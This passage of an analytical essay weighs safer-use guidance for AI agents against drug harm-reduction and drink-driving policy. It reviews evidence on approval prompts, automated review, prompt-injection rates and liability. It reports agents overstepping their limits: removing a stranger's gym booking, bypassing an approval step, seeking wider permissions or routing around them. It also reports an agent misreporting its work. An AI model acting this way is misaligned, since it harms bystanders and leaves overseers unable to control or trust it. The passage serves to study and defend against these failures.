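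National trends do not settle the question either. American overdose deaths fell sharply in 2024, after many states had expanded access to naloxone and syringe programs. Brookings' *Progress under threat* lists this expansion and easier access to addiction treatment among several changes that may have helped, but concludes that it is hard to say which policies caused the fall.

From April 2025, Ontario, Canada, prohibited supervised consumption sites, where staff watch over people as they take drugs, within 200 meters of schools and child care centers. Most of the affected sites closed or became treatment centers that do not provide clean needles. There is little research on whether such sites reduce overdose deaths in the surrounding area. *Supervised consumption sites and population-level overdose mortality*, a review covering 2016 to 2024, found only six suitable studies, all Canadian.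 Only two compared areas with sites to matched or constructed comparison areas.

In January 2026, British Columbia also ended a three-year trial that allowed adults to possess small amounts of some illegal drugs. The trial changed the law rather than offering ways to make drug use safer, so its results are weak evidence about the effects of clean needles or advice. Oregon had a similar policy from 2021 until 2024. Noah Spencer estimated in 2023 that it increased overdose deaths, but Michael Zoorob and colleagues found no effect in 2024 after accounting for the spread of fentanyl.

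Politicians often treat all these policies as one package, and voters angry about public drug use may too. For agents, the closest equivalent of decriminalization is an employer lifting its ban. Publishing a guide is a smaller step, because most people can already legally use an agent at home.

### What experienced users of an agent do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) provides some direct evidence on how people's caution changes as they use an agent. It examined how people supervise Claude Code, which at the time asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings.

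| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | About 5% | About 9% |

A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops. The newer users in the first row had completed fewer than 50 sessions, and those in the second row had completed about 10. Auto-approval passed 40 percent by about 750 sessions.

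Anthropic suggests that experienced users supervise the agent differently rather than less carefully. A beginner who approves every action can stop a bad one by refusing it, so they rarely need to interrupt. Someone who lets the agent run has to step in while it is working.

The interruptions offer only limited support for this. Experienced users still left more than 90 percent of turns alone, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Many interruptions also had little to do with safety. Users most often interrupted to correct the agent or give it missing technical information (32 percent), and next most often because it was slow, stuck or excessive (17 percent). A user who interrupts to fix a programming mistake may not notice that the agent is about to send a password to a stranger.

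The data cannot show whether safety advice makes people careless, because Anthropic did not compare people who had read it with people who had not. More experienced users may have read more advice, but they have also had more practice and more time to get tired of approval prompts.

The change may also be partly a selection effect, if people who like auto-approval from the start are more likely to keep using the agent. Anthropic's figures cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by February 2026 must have averaged about five a day. Such heavy users probably differ from the average beginner.

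Someone who uses auto-approval may be following good advice, such as Willison's recommendation to skip approval prompts only in a sandbox. In Anthropic's figures, a programmer who does this counts the same as one who turns off the prompts on a laptop that holds client records. Anthropic acknowledges that there may be safeguards it cannot observe.

The February figures also show how people reacted to a default that many no longer have. In August 2026, Anthropic began to replace approval prompts with an automated check as the default for most individual and team plans, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The check allows actions it classifies as safe and blocks those it classifies as risky. Before the change, 25 percent of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, and about half of active users of the command-line version had written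 rules that let certain commands run without asking.

The new default could also lead to risk compensation. Users at businesses that adopted it completed about 25 percent more pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code). If the new check caused all of that increase, and risk grows in proportion to the work done, the check would have to remove more than 20 percent of the risk per task to leave users safer overall. Users may also give the agent more dangerous tasks, which a count of pull requests would miss. The next section covers how well the check and the old prompts catch dangerous actions.

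Comparing agent use before and after a guide appeared would be weak evidence of whether the guide increased use, because use is growing quickly anyway. The share of GitHub projects with activity by coding agents more than doubled between late 2025 and Anthropic's study of sessions up to April 2026. Almost any guide published in those months would seem to have attracted users.

A company that makes agents could run a randomized test of safer-use guidance in its product. When people first try to turn off approvals, half would see a short guide to sandboxes and half would see only the usual confirmation. If the group shown the guide used more sandboxes over the next month but also connected many more accounts to their agents than the other group did, that would be risk compensation.

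## Which precautions work for agents?

In the worked example, isolation removed 70 percent of an owner's losses, but that figure was only an illustration. Companies and researchers have measured how well some precautions stop dangerous actions or attacks. For the others, the main support is the judgment of security specialists.

Some precautions check each action before the agent takes it. Others limit how much damage any action can do, so they still help when a check fails.

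### Approval prompts

In principle, an approval prompt can stop almost any harmful action, whether caused by a mistake or an attack, but only if the user reads the prompt, understands it and refuses. Someone who doesn't program may not be able to tell a command that clears temporary files from one that erases a whole folder.

Users of Claude Code accepted 93 percent of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In August 2026, Anthropic put the figure at 97 percent and suggested that many users were approving by reflex. The approval rate alone doesn't show this, because most commands are harmless. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a user who rejected only the dangerous ones would still approve 99.9 percent.

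A better test is to show people a command they should refuse. Anthropic published such a test in August. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 testers to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous ran.

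Just 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused. Claude Code's automated check, a model that reviews the agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89 percent). Anthropic also reported how often only one of the two stopped a command, which is enough to work out the full breakdown:

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

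Adding a person to the automated check would have stopped only six more commands. The testers refused about 15 percent of the commands the check blocked, but only 5 percent of those it missed. Commands that got past the check also tended to get past people, so the two together protect less than one might expect from their separate rates.

Testers also got worse as a session went on, a pattern known as approval fatigue. They refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early on and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. But fatigue explains only part of the problem, since testers let through about five in six dangerous commands even at the start. Showing fewer prompts would help, but it probably wouldn't make people nearly as reliable as the automated check.

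One reason to be careful with these numbers is that Anthropic was testing its own product. The results also depend on which dangerous commands the study used. The testers had none of their own files at stake, so they may have approved commands they would refuse on their own laptops, though they knew someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful than usual. The large gap between people and the check is probably real, especially since browser users also click through warnings they see often. But the exact figure of 13.6 percent may not apply to people using agents at home.

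Even with a much better detection rate, reviewing prompts would take a lot of time. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and users catch 13.6 percent of the dangerous ones, they have to read about 7,400 prompts for each dangerous command they stop. At five seconds a prompt, that takes around ten hours.

The choice between a flat warning and a guide depends partly on how much the precaution reduces losses. In the worked example, 20 percent of users took the precaution after a warning and 60 percent after a guide. If the precaution were approval prompts and they removed 13.6 percent of losses, the guide would do more harm than the warning once it attracted over about 6 percent more users. With a precaution that removed 89 percent of losses, that threshold would rise to about 76 percent. This calculation is rough because it assumes that every dangerous command does the same damage and that all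 losses come from such commands.

Prompts may work better if they are rare and concern larger decisions. Claude Code users rejected 39 percent of the plans it presented for approval, compared with 3 percent of individual actions. People reject plans for reasons besides safety, such as preferring a different approach, but the higher rate suggests that they read them. An email agent could therefore draft a batch of replies and ask once before sending them.

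Approval also has to come early enough to prevent harm. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives the example of an agent that summarizes customer cases and drafts responses. A person can refuse to send a response, but by then the agent has read the sensitive records and may be able to disclose them another way.

### Automated review

In Claude Code's automated review, called auto mode, one part scans web pages, files and other material before the agent processes them, and adds a warning if something looks like a prompt injection. A second part reviews actions that could do real damage before the agent takes them.

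The second reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the pages the agent has read. This makes it harder for the agent's reasoning, or an attacker's hidden text, to influence the decision. A quick first pass flags anything suspicious, and a slower second pass examines what it flagged. In Anthropic's tests on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees, the first pass alone would have blocked 8.5 percent, and the two passes together 0.4 percent.

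When the check blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer method. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

Anthropic also tried the check on 52 real cases in which Claude Code had gone beyond what its users wanted, and it missed 17 percent of them. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, someone who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

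Anthropic calls the check "arguably a regression" for people who already review every action carefully. The company still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to systems that customers depend on.

Later evidence from Anthropic is also favorable, though it has its own weaknesses. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, wrote artificial attacks to find gaps in the check. After Anthropic strengthened the check, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with automated review. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

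The August change to the default applied only to new Claude Code sessions. It does not override settings users have already chosen, although some may see one message inviting them to switch. In October, Anthropic announced that it would extend the default to most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. People who had turned off all permission checks have the most to gain from the new default, but they may have to switch to it themselves.

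Owners of other agents can add a program that applies fixed rules to each action. *AgentWall* (Aravind, 2026) describes one that works with OpenClaw and can allow an action, block it or ask the user. In the developer's own test, it made the intended decision for 13 of 14 sample actions, and its one error was to block a deletion instead of asking about it. This is weak evidence because the sample was tiny and the developer chose it. Fixed rules are easier to inspect than a model's judgment, but they cannot determine whether the user wanted an unusual deletion.

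### Instructions typed in chat

The easiest precaution is to type an instruction such as "never delete anything without asking me". This can prevent misunderstandings, but nothing forces the model to follow it. Such an instruction did not protect Summer Yue's email, and an attacker can contradict it with hidden text.

OpenAI calls instructions alone "a weak defense". In its example, a developer asks an agent to fix a bug, but the project's files contain instructions to install unapproved software and turn off a security test. The system that stores the code can enforce rules that block both changes even if the agent attempts them.

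Owners can't replace every written instruction with a setting, though. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined the security rules that programmers write in a file of standing instructions for Claude Code. An automated classifier estimated that Claude Code's built-in controls could cover 16.6 percent of these rules, and a comparison with human judgments showed that the estimate was too high. A permission setting can block a command, a folder or a website, but it can't enforce "never commit secrets" (never save passwords in a project's code), because that depends on what a file contains.

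Written instructions are useful for preferences that settings can't express, but they shouldn't be the only protection for anything the owner can't risk losing.

### How often prompt injection succeeds

AI companies publish test results for new models in documents called system cards. In September 2026, Anthropic reported these success rates for prompt injections against Claude Fable 5.1:

| Test | Without special safeguards | With safeguards |
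|---|---|---|
| Known attacks, within 15 tries | 1.0% | Not reported |
| Coding, adaptive attacker | 9.3% of tries | 2.1% |
| Coding, stronger adaptive attacker | 56.9% of tries | 12.8% |
| Controlling a computer's screen, adaptive attacker | 0.07% of tries | 0.07% |
| Web browsing, attacks developed on an older model | 2.6% of tries | 0% |

The adaptive attackers were automated tools that could refine their attacks on the test scenarios themselves, with up to 200 tries at each. Real attackers usually know less about their target and risk detection if they keep trying, so 57 percent is not a forecast for ordinary users. Still, with repeated tries, the stronger tool got past the safeguards at least once in 36 of the 40 coding scenarios.

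Some of these failures happened because a safeguard against one danger increased another. A filter meant to stop people from using Fable 5.1 for hacking passed many of the coding requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the test without special safeguards, the stronger attacker succeeded only against that older model.

The choice of model may matter as much as the settings. The security company Gray Swan tested models on the set of known attacks, and Anthropic published the results. The most resistant model from another company failed 9.2 percent of the time within 15 tries, and most failed between 24 and 53 percent of the time. OpenClaw users can choose their agent's model, so switching to a more resistant one may take only a few minutes.

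A separate evaluation, which Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, supports the same conclusion. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models with automated review. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.8 percent succeeded with OpenAI's version of automated review and 19 percent with full access. OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly afterward, which could change the result.

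OpenAI's tests also suggest that agents face more danger than chatbots. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), few attacks succeeded when someone typed them into the chat, but more succeeded when they arrived through tools and outside content.

Agents' resistance to attacks has improved quickly. VentureBeat reports that in tests published in May 2026, attacks on Opus 4.8 as a browser agent succeeded 31.5 percent of the time without safeguards and 0.5 percent with them. But a good score can soon become out of date. The Decoder reported a 2.0 percent success rate within 15 tries for attacks on Claude Opus 5. In the September results, which included hundreds of newer attacks, the rate for the same model was 4.8 percent.

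A low success rate can still produce many victims because an attacker can send the same email to many people. Single attempts with the known attacks succeeded 0.1 percent of the time against Fable 5.1. If that rate held for an email that reached 100,000 agents, the attacker could expect to hijack about 100 of them. OpenAI has acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Owners therefore also need precautions that limit what a hijacked agent can do.

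### Isolation

Isolation limits the damage from an agent's mistakes, from hidden instructions and from malicious add-ons, but it doesn't protect connected accounts or the files inside the isolated area. As Aravind points out, an agent in a container can still run the wrong command.

How much work a sandbox takes depends heavily on the product. A cloud agent may need none from the owner, but setting up a sandbox at home can take hours. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but "high-maintenance", because users have to configure each new capability, and tasks that need the internet or the main computer break the isolation.

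A setup mistake can also remove the protection without the owner noticing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

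At home, a shared folder, a synced cloud drive or a signed-in browser could create a similar gap in the sandbox. Owners can check from inside the sandbox by trying to open a harmless file on the main computer or a website the sandbox should block.

### Least privilege and read-only access

Clinton recommends applying least privilege by removing the agent's ability to take the actions that worry a company most, such as deleting a database. He warns that this works less well if the agent can also control a browser or run commands, since it might delete the same data that way.

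Anthropic, for example, gave narrow permissions to one of its own agents, which helps staff respond to security incidents. The agent could read internal logs, post messages in Slack and create documents, but it could not edit or delete anything or change permissions. The worst outcome Clinton's team could come up with was some mildly sensitive log entries appearing in a restricted channel.

For someone who wants help with email, a good compromise is an agent that can write drafts but not send them. Clinton recommends this when the agent also uses web search results, which may contain an attacker's instructions. The owner has to press "send" on each reply, but the agent still does most of the writing. Read-only access is similarly easy to set up, though it does not rule out leaks.

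Owners should set permissions themselves instead of asking the agent to do it. Anthropic describes a case where someone asked Claude to arrange read-only access to billing records. Claude tried to grant full administrative control of the account, but an automated check stopped it.

Permissions also can't always capture a task's purpose. OpenAI imagines an agent that pays invoices and finds that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to expire. The agent may have permission to pay that company that amount, but renewing would commit the business to a new contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. Requiring separate approval for new commitments would catch this, and the requests could be rare enough for people to read them.

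### Separate accounts

An owner can give an agent its own email address and calendar and forward only the messages it needs. An attacker who takes control of the agent then gets those messages instead of years of private correspondence, and can't use the owner's main mailbox to reset passwords for other services.

This may take less than an hour to set up, but it makes the agent less convenient. The agent cannot find an old message unless the owner forwards it, and its replies come from an unfamiliar address. A prepaid card with a small balance would cap losses from purchases. The agent could still send something false or offensive from its own account.

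Clinton writes that the environment where an agent runs "should never hold a credential worth stealing", and the cloud version of Claude Cowork keeps the real keys outside its sandbox. OpenAI recommends short-lived keys that work for only one task. These recommendations come from experts at companies that sell agents, but they follow long-standing practice in computer security.

### Limits on where data can go

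Clinton calls a list of approved websites and services "your strongest control against prompt injection". The list doesn't stop an agent from being hijacked, though, and a hijacked agent that can delete files could still delete them.

Clinton adds that such a limit leaves "nowhere attacker-controlled to send anything", which slightly overstates the protection. An attacker may have an account on an approved service. A public page and a private one can also share a web address, so a list of approved sites cannot always allow one and block the other.

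A similar incident happened inside Anthropic without an attacker. Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive and, when that failed, tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The automated check blocked the attempt. A list of approved sites would have allowed it if programmers had added the code-sharing site for their ordinary work.

These limits are also hard to combine with open-ended web research, since the owner can't list every useful website in advance. Someone at home may get much of the benefit by dividing the work between two agents. One can search the web but has no private data, and the other can read private files but can't use the web or send messages. The owner then has to copy information between them and check it for anything suspicious.

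### Logs, backups and revocation

Some precautions help only after something has gone wrong. An activity log can show which files an agent opened and which messages it sent, but somebody has to find the problem in it. After the cybersecurity tests that reached real systems, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records and identified three incidents. It missed a fourth, from January 2026, until August. It then scanned about 481 million records and found no others of similar severity. An owner who glances at a log once a month could easily miss something too.

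Owners shouldn't rely on the agent's own account of its work. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a test of four coding agents, one agent began its final message by reporting that it had written both requested functions, but its code passed none of the task's hidden tests. A log from the email provider or the program that runs the tools is better evidence than the agent's summary.

Backups have to be somewhere the agent can't change, because an agent that deletes a folder might also delete a backup next to it. Programmers often have a form of backup already, because they use software that records earlier versions of their code. This is partly why Anthropic's automated review lets Claude Code edit files inside a project without a check. Backups can't undo a leak of private information, however.

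Owners can cancel an agent's access most reliably at the email service or bank. Cancelling access may not stop tasks already running, so OpenAI advises companies to check that it does. People at home can find the page for disconnecting the agent on their phone before they need it, then disconnect the agent once as a test. This takes a few minutes and could mean losing a few messages instead of a whole mailbox.

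### Protection for the effort

The table ranks the precautions for someone who runs an agent at home and wants it to help with email. The ranking is a matter of judgment because the measured results come from different tests and cover only part of the risk.

| Rank | Precaution | Effort | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Remove the ability to delete, send or pay | Minutes | Expert judgment |
| 2 | Keep bank accounts and the main mailbox disconnected | Minutes to set up, then some inconvenience | Expert judgment |
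| 3 | Use automated review | Little or none if the product includes it | Measured: blocked 89% of planted commands and 83% of 52 real cases |
| 4 | Choose a model that resists prompt injection | Minutes | Measured: success within 15 tries ranged from 1% to about 53% |
| 5 | Keep backups and test how to revoke access | About an hour | Expert judgment |
| 6 | Isolate the agent | None in some cloud products, hours at home | Expert judgment |
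| 7 | Limit where it can send data | Hours, plus upkeep | Expert judgment |
| 8 | Type safety instructions | Seconds | Expert judgment: unreliable alone |
| 9 | Approve every action | Constant attention | Measured: people stopped 13.6% of planted commands |

The first two precautions rank highest because they are quick and don't depend on anyone noticing an attack. But they conflict with what many people want from an agent. Someone who insists on letting it send email from their main account gives up much of that protection, so automated review and the choice of model matter more.

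Safety instructions may protect less than requiring approval for every action, but they rank higher because they take almost no effort. Requiring approval only for payments, deletions and messages to strangers would rank much higher than requiring it for everything, as long as those requests stay rare.

A programmer would need to rank the precautions differently. A coding agent has to run commands and change files, so removing those abilities would make it useless. Isolation would come first, as it does for Willison. An accountant with clients' records may find it worth hours of work to limit where data can go.

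## Harm to other people and models that keep changing

Most precautions in that ranking protect the agent's owner. An agent can also hurt people who never chose to use it and can't change its settings.

### A stranger on a waiting list

In August 2026, ABC News in Australia reported that a man named Andrew had asked OpenClaw to book his gym classes. The agent found that it could book months further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for one class and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. It replied that it had already cancelled the reservation of the person in first place, as a test, so he was now third.

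Andrew told the agent to undo the removal, but it couldn't. The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* explains that the booking system checked who was making a request when someone joined a waiting list, but not when someone cancelled. The stranger would have had to rejoin at the back, and apparently nobody told them that they had been removed.

Accounts differ on how far Andrew prompted this. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that the agent removed the stranger after Andrew asked to move up, while The Next Web reports that the first cancellation came before he had asked for anything. Andrew works for a company that sells AI products, and Information Age reports that many readers doubted his story. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the government's cyber security agency, still published advice about it the next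 day. ASD (2026) recommends that a person review and approve an agent's actions, particularly those that could affect other users of a service.

Isolating the agent in a perfect sandbox would not have helped, because it needed only access to the booking system to remove the stranger.

Agents also put their owners' contacts at risk. After Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, gave OpenClaw access to iMessage, it sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and spammed other contacts, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026). Those recipients could see that something was wrong, but people whose emails an agent leaks may never find out that it had read them.

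Attackers can also use a hijacked agent to harm strangers. DataDome's *How Threat Actors Turned OpenClaw Into a Scraping Botnet* describes traffic from servers running OpenClaw to the websites of DataDome's customers. Most of it came from programs copying prices and product listings, but some came from attempts to take over accounts or commit payment fraud. DataDome sells protection against such traffic, and some of the servers may have belonged to criminals who installed OpenClaw themselves. Digital Watch's *OpenClaw exploits spark a major security alert* reports that analysts have linked more than 30,000 compromised installations to campaigns that intercept messages and spread malware.

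The servers DataDome found were overwhelmingly on cheap cloud hosts, so most of their owners had kept OpenClaw off their own computers, as many guides recommend. This may have protected the owners' files, but it did not protect the strangers. Installing updates and putting a password on the control page would have helped both the owners and the strangers.

Drug use and sex can also hurt other people, but a clean needle or a condom protects both people involved. A guide to using agents more safely can protect their owners without reducing the risk to everyone else, and it can increase that risk if it attracts new users.

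The worked example can show how much this matters. The warning left 480 users without precautions and 120 with them, and the guide left 300 and 450. Suppose each unprotected agent does the same average harm to other people, and precautions remove a share q of it. The guide then reduces harm to others only if:

330 × (1 − q) < 180

This requires q to be more than about 45 percent. If precautions removed only 20 percent, the guide would still reduce total losses as long as the harm to others stayed below about $96 a year for each unprotected agent. Nobody has measured q, but it probably varies a lot between precautions. For example, removing an agent's ability to send messages protects other people much better than moving the agent to another machine.

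### Drink-driving

Drink-driving policy combines a ban with safer alternatives. The law bans only the act that endangers other people, which is driving with more than a certain amount of alcohol in the blood, and police enforce it with tests and penalties. Adults may still drink, and public campaigns encourage them to choose a designated driver.

Utah lowered its blood alcohol limit for drivers from 0.08 to 0.05 percent at the end of 2018, making it the strictest in the country. The state's fatal crashes per mile driven fell by 19.8 percent between 2016 and 2019, compared with 5.6 percent nationally, according to Insurance Journal's *Fewer Crashes After Utah Sets Nation’s Strictest DUI Law, Study Shows* (2022). Rates in neighboring states also fell less than Utah's.

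The ban and the alternatives seem to have worked together. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration found that more than 22 percent of drinkers changed their behavior once the law took effect, most often by making sure they had a sober ride. Police made slightly fewer drink-driving arrests in 2019 than in 2016, so the improvement probably did not come from catching many more drivers.

It may not have lasted, however. The table uses figures from *Report on Utahs 0.05 BAC Law* (2024).

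| Year | All road deaths | Alcohol-related deaths | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 248 | 27 | 11% |
| 2020 | 276 | 48 | 17% |
| 2021 | 332 | 61 | 18% |
| 2022 | 319 | 67 | 21% |
| 2023 | 279 | 47 | 17% |

The pandemic makes these years hard to interpret, and the figures start after the law changed, so they can't show what would have happened under the old limit. But a general rise in dangerous driving would not explain why alcohol's share of the deaths also rose. *Do alcohol control policies work?*, which assessed earlier reviews, rates the effect of blood alcohol limits on their own as uncertain. One of those reviews found that limits reduced injuries only when combined with other measures.

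Evidence for designated drivers is also limited. A government review cited by NHTSA could not determine whether programs to promote them work. In a 1996 roadside survey described in *Latest Approaches to Preventing Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism*, about a third of designated drivers had drunk alcohol, although 95 percent were below the legal limit. Critics also worry that passengers drink more when someone else is driving, which would be risk compensation. But a drunk passenger is much less dangerous to other people than a drunk driver.

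Advisers could treat agents similarly by ruling out the acts most likely to hurt others and offering an easy alternative. An agent that drafts emails for its owner to send is a bit like a sober ride, because the owner still gets most of what they wanted. Enforcement would be harder, because police can measure a driver's blood alcohol at the roadside but have no equivalent test for an agent on someone's laptop. Employers, banks and mail services can set limits on their own systems, but elsewhere the rule would only be advice.

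### An upgrade changes the risk

An agent's behavior can change suddenly when its developer releases a new model, even if the owner changes nothing, whereas a condom works the same way from year to year.

An agent that helps Anthropic's staff respond to security incidents could read logs, post in Slack and create documents. In November 2025, the security team moved it from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.5. According to Clinton, the team gave it no new tools, permissions or prompts.

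During an incident soon afterward, the agent found the cause in an error report before the responsible person had arrived. It had finished its assigned task, but it then used Slack to ask another agent, which could write code, for a fix. The second agent wrote one, and a person reviewed it before it reached the live system. Clinton's team later learned from the first agent's logs how it had arrived at the idea of asking the other agent.

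The first agent had never had permission to change code. But it could post messages, and one of the recipients could write code, so the agent had more power than its list of permissions suggested. The older model had not used this route, so a security review based on that model's usual behavior would have missed it.

The human review still worked because it did not depend on anyone predicting the agent's behavior. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes a similar case with a worse outcome. A company's agent had fixed a bug, but the head of engineering, who was supposed to approve the change, was off work in another time zone. The agent bypassed the approval step and released the fix.

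Clinton concludes that companies should not base an agent's limits on what they believe current models can do, and suggests designing for the model they expect in six months. Anthropic liked the result enough to make this kind of cooperation between agents a regular part of its work, but the same initiative could do damage at a company where nobody reviews the code.

New models can also reduce risk. Peter Steinberger told Information Age that the latest models from leading companies usually refuse to do what Andrew's agent did, and resistance to prompt injection has improved quickly. An upgrade might make an agent less likely to obey an attacker but more likely to find an unexpected way to finish a task. Owners can't assume that the two effects cancel out.

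Drug services have also had to advise people about a changing risk, as fentanyl made old habits much more dangerous. Guides to agents should therefore carry a date and favor advice about what an agent can access over advice about how a particular model behaves. A guide that says a model asks before deleting may be wrong next month, but an agent without the ability to delete still can't do so after the model changes, unless it has another route, such as a browser or a second agent that will help it.

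### No addiction, less stigma, more benefit

Much of the case for harm reduction in drug policy rests on addiction and shame, which matter little in the use of AI agents. A flat warning against risky agents is therefore more worth trying than one against heroin.

The benefits of agents are a reason to teach people to use them more safely rather than ask them to stop. Giving up an agent that saves an hour a day is a real loss, and many people will refuse for sensible reasons.

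But the benefits go mainly to the owner, while other people bear some of the risk. Andrew would have gained a place in a class, and a stranger would have lost one. In *Jonathan Zittrain on Controlling AI Agents* (Zittrain, Frazier and Patja, 2024), the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain worries that when agents act between different organizations, "nobody is asked to internalize the risk". An owner who carefully weighs the risks and benefits to themselves can still give an agent too much access. Advice that appeals only to self-interest will not correct this, which is one reason to want rules or liability as well.

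### When the user's agent does the damage

The user who gave an agent its task may share responsibility with the companies behind it, as Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) points out. Those companies may also try to use their terms of service to leave most of the risk with the user.

Since January 1, 2026, California has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The text in GovBuddy's *AB 316* still allows other defenses, including that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was at fault. A Californian in Andrew's position could still argue that nobody would expect a request for a gym class to end in an attack on the booking system.

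IMDA's paper illustrates this problem with a hypothetical case that resembles Andrew's, although the paper appeared three months earlier. Alice tells her agent to sign her up at midnight for a popular class. She has told it to ask before doing anything sensitive. The agent needs her details from an online document, but the storage service is down for maintenance. It decides that Alice is asleep and the class will soon be full, so it hacks the service. The attack causes further disruption and exposes other customers' documents, and some of those customers become victims of identity theft.

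The lawyers and other specialists IMDA consulted could not agree on a simple answer. To show that Alice was negligent, the victims would have to prove that she took less care than she should have. The group suggested comparing her with a "reasonable non-technical user", who might do no more than type the same instruction. The victims would also have to show that this type of harm was foreseeable. Some members thought that anyone who uses an agent accepts the risk of unpredictable behavior, because it is now well known. According to Slaughter and May, if everyone took reasonable care and the harm happened anyway, English law typically leaves the losses with the victims unless a contract assigns them to someone else.

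Gabriel Weil, a law professor quoted by Stanciuc, warns that current American law could leave nobody liable for some acts by AI agents that would be crimes if a person committed them.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that users could become easier to sue as the dangers become common knowledge. Official advice may speed this up, because once a government has told people not to let agents act without approval, a user who ignores the advice will find it harder to call the result unforeseeable. A flat warning and a guide could both have this effect, but a guide gives courts a clearer idea of what a careful user does.

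A user's consent may not be enough to make an agent's access lawful. PYMNTS reports that in March 2026 an American court temporarily blocked Perplexity's shopping agent from logging in to Amazon accounts. The account holders had asked it to log in, but Amazon had not given permission. The case, now on appeal, is against Perplexity, not its users.

Even clear rules would do little for many victims. The person who lost their place at the gym can't claim anything from Andrew without knowing he exists.

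### What deserves a firm "no"

A guide can contain prohibitions and still be harm reduction, just as British advice on safer bed-sharing rules out sofas.

Three Singapore government agencies took this approach in an advisory for users of personal agents. Lee (2026), in *Singapore authorities urge strict limits on AI agent autonomy*, reports that the agencies advise people not to connect banking, government or healthcare accounts to an agent, and not to share passwords, card details or one-time login codes with it. The agencies also tell users that they remain responsible for what their agents do and may be liable for it.

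These prohibitions seem right for most people. A mistake in such an account can do serious, irreversible damage, and paying a bill by hand takes only a few minutes. The case against sharing passwords and login codes is even clearer, because an agent that has them can reach accounts its owner never meant to connect. A guide could make an exception for read-only access to a bank account through the bank's own system, which is less dangerous.

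Other people's confidential records belong on the list too. A doctor may decide to risk their own email, but the patients have not agreed to risk their medical histories. The answer should be "no" unless the organization responsible for the records has approved and secured the agent.

An ordinary mailbox is harder to classify. It contains private messages from other people and often login codes, so a strict adviser could rule it out on the same grounds. But email is one of the main reasons people want an agent, and many would ignore the whole guide if it started by forbidding access to email. It seems better to prohibit the agent from sending, deleting or publishing anything without the owner's approval, and to keep login codes out of any mailbox it can read. Removing the agent's ability to send, delete or publish is safer still, where possible.

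## What safer-use guidance for agents should contain

A list of refusals doesn't explain how to set up an agent or what to do when one goes wrong. Several governments and companies published fuller guides in 2026. Most of their precautions are the same, but a few important ones conflict, and most of the guides offer little help with recovery.

### The guides of 2026

Microsoft published one of the first safer-use guides in February. Its approach is close to Tobener's "try not to do that, but if you do". Microsoft considers OpenClaw unsuitable for an ordinary home or work computer and suggests that most organizations may be right not to use it. For those who do, it lists five basic steps: running OpenClaw in isolation, giving it its own accounts and no sensitive data, checking its saved instructions for changes, backing up its files, and reinstalling it regularly.

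In March, the vulnerability database of China's industry ministry issued "six dos and six don'ts", which GMT8 Press translated. Later that month, CNCERT and an industry association released guidelines for individuals, companies and cloud providers, according to *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks* (Cui, 2026).

Singapore followed in May with IMDA's *Case Study* (2026), which describes how to run OpenClaw responsibly, drawing on the experience of government agencies and companies such as Grab and Tencent. Two weeks later, the country's Cyber Security Agency (CSA) condensed this guidance into six recommendations for individuals and ten for organizations in its *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026).

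The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, published *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) in June. The brief covers agents in general. CSA's *Joint Advisory by the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore* (2026) is for consumers, and three agencies issued it on November 6, after Meta launched Muse in Singapore. The last column of the table relies on Lee's and AsiaOne's accounts of the advisory's five steps.

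| | Microsoft, February | China, March | Singapore, May | Frontier Model Forum, June | Singapore, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where to run the agent | Virtual machine or separate device | Virtual machine, container or dedicated device | Dedicated device or separate cloud server | Sandbox | Not covered |
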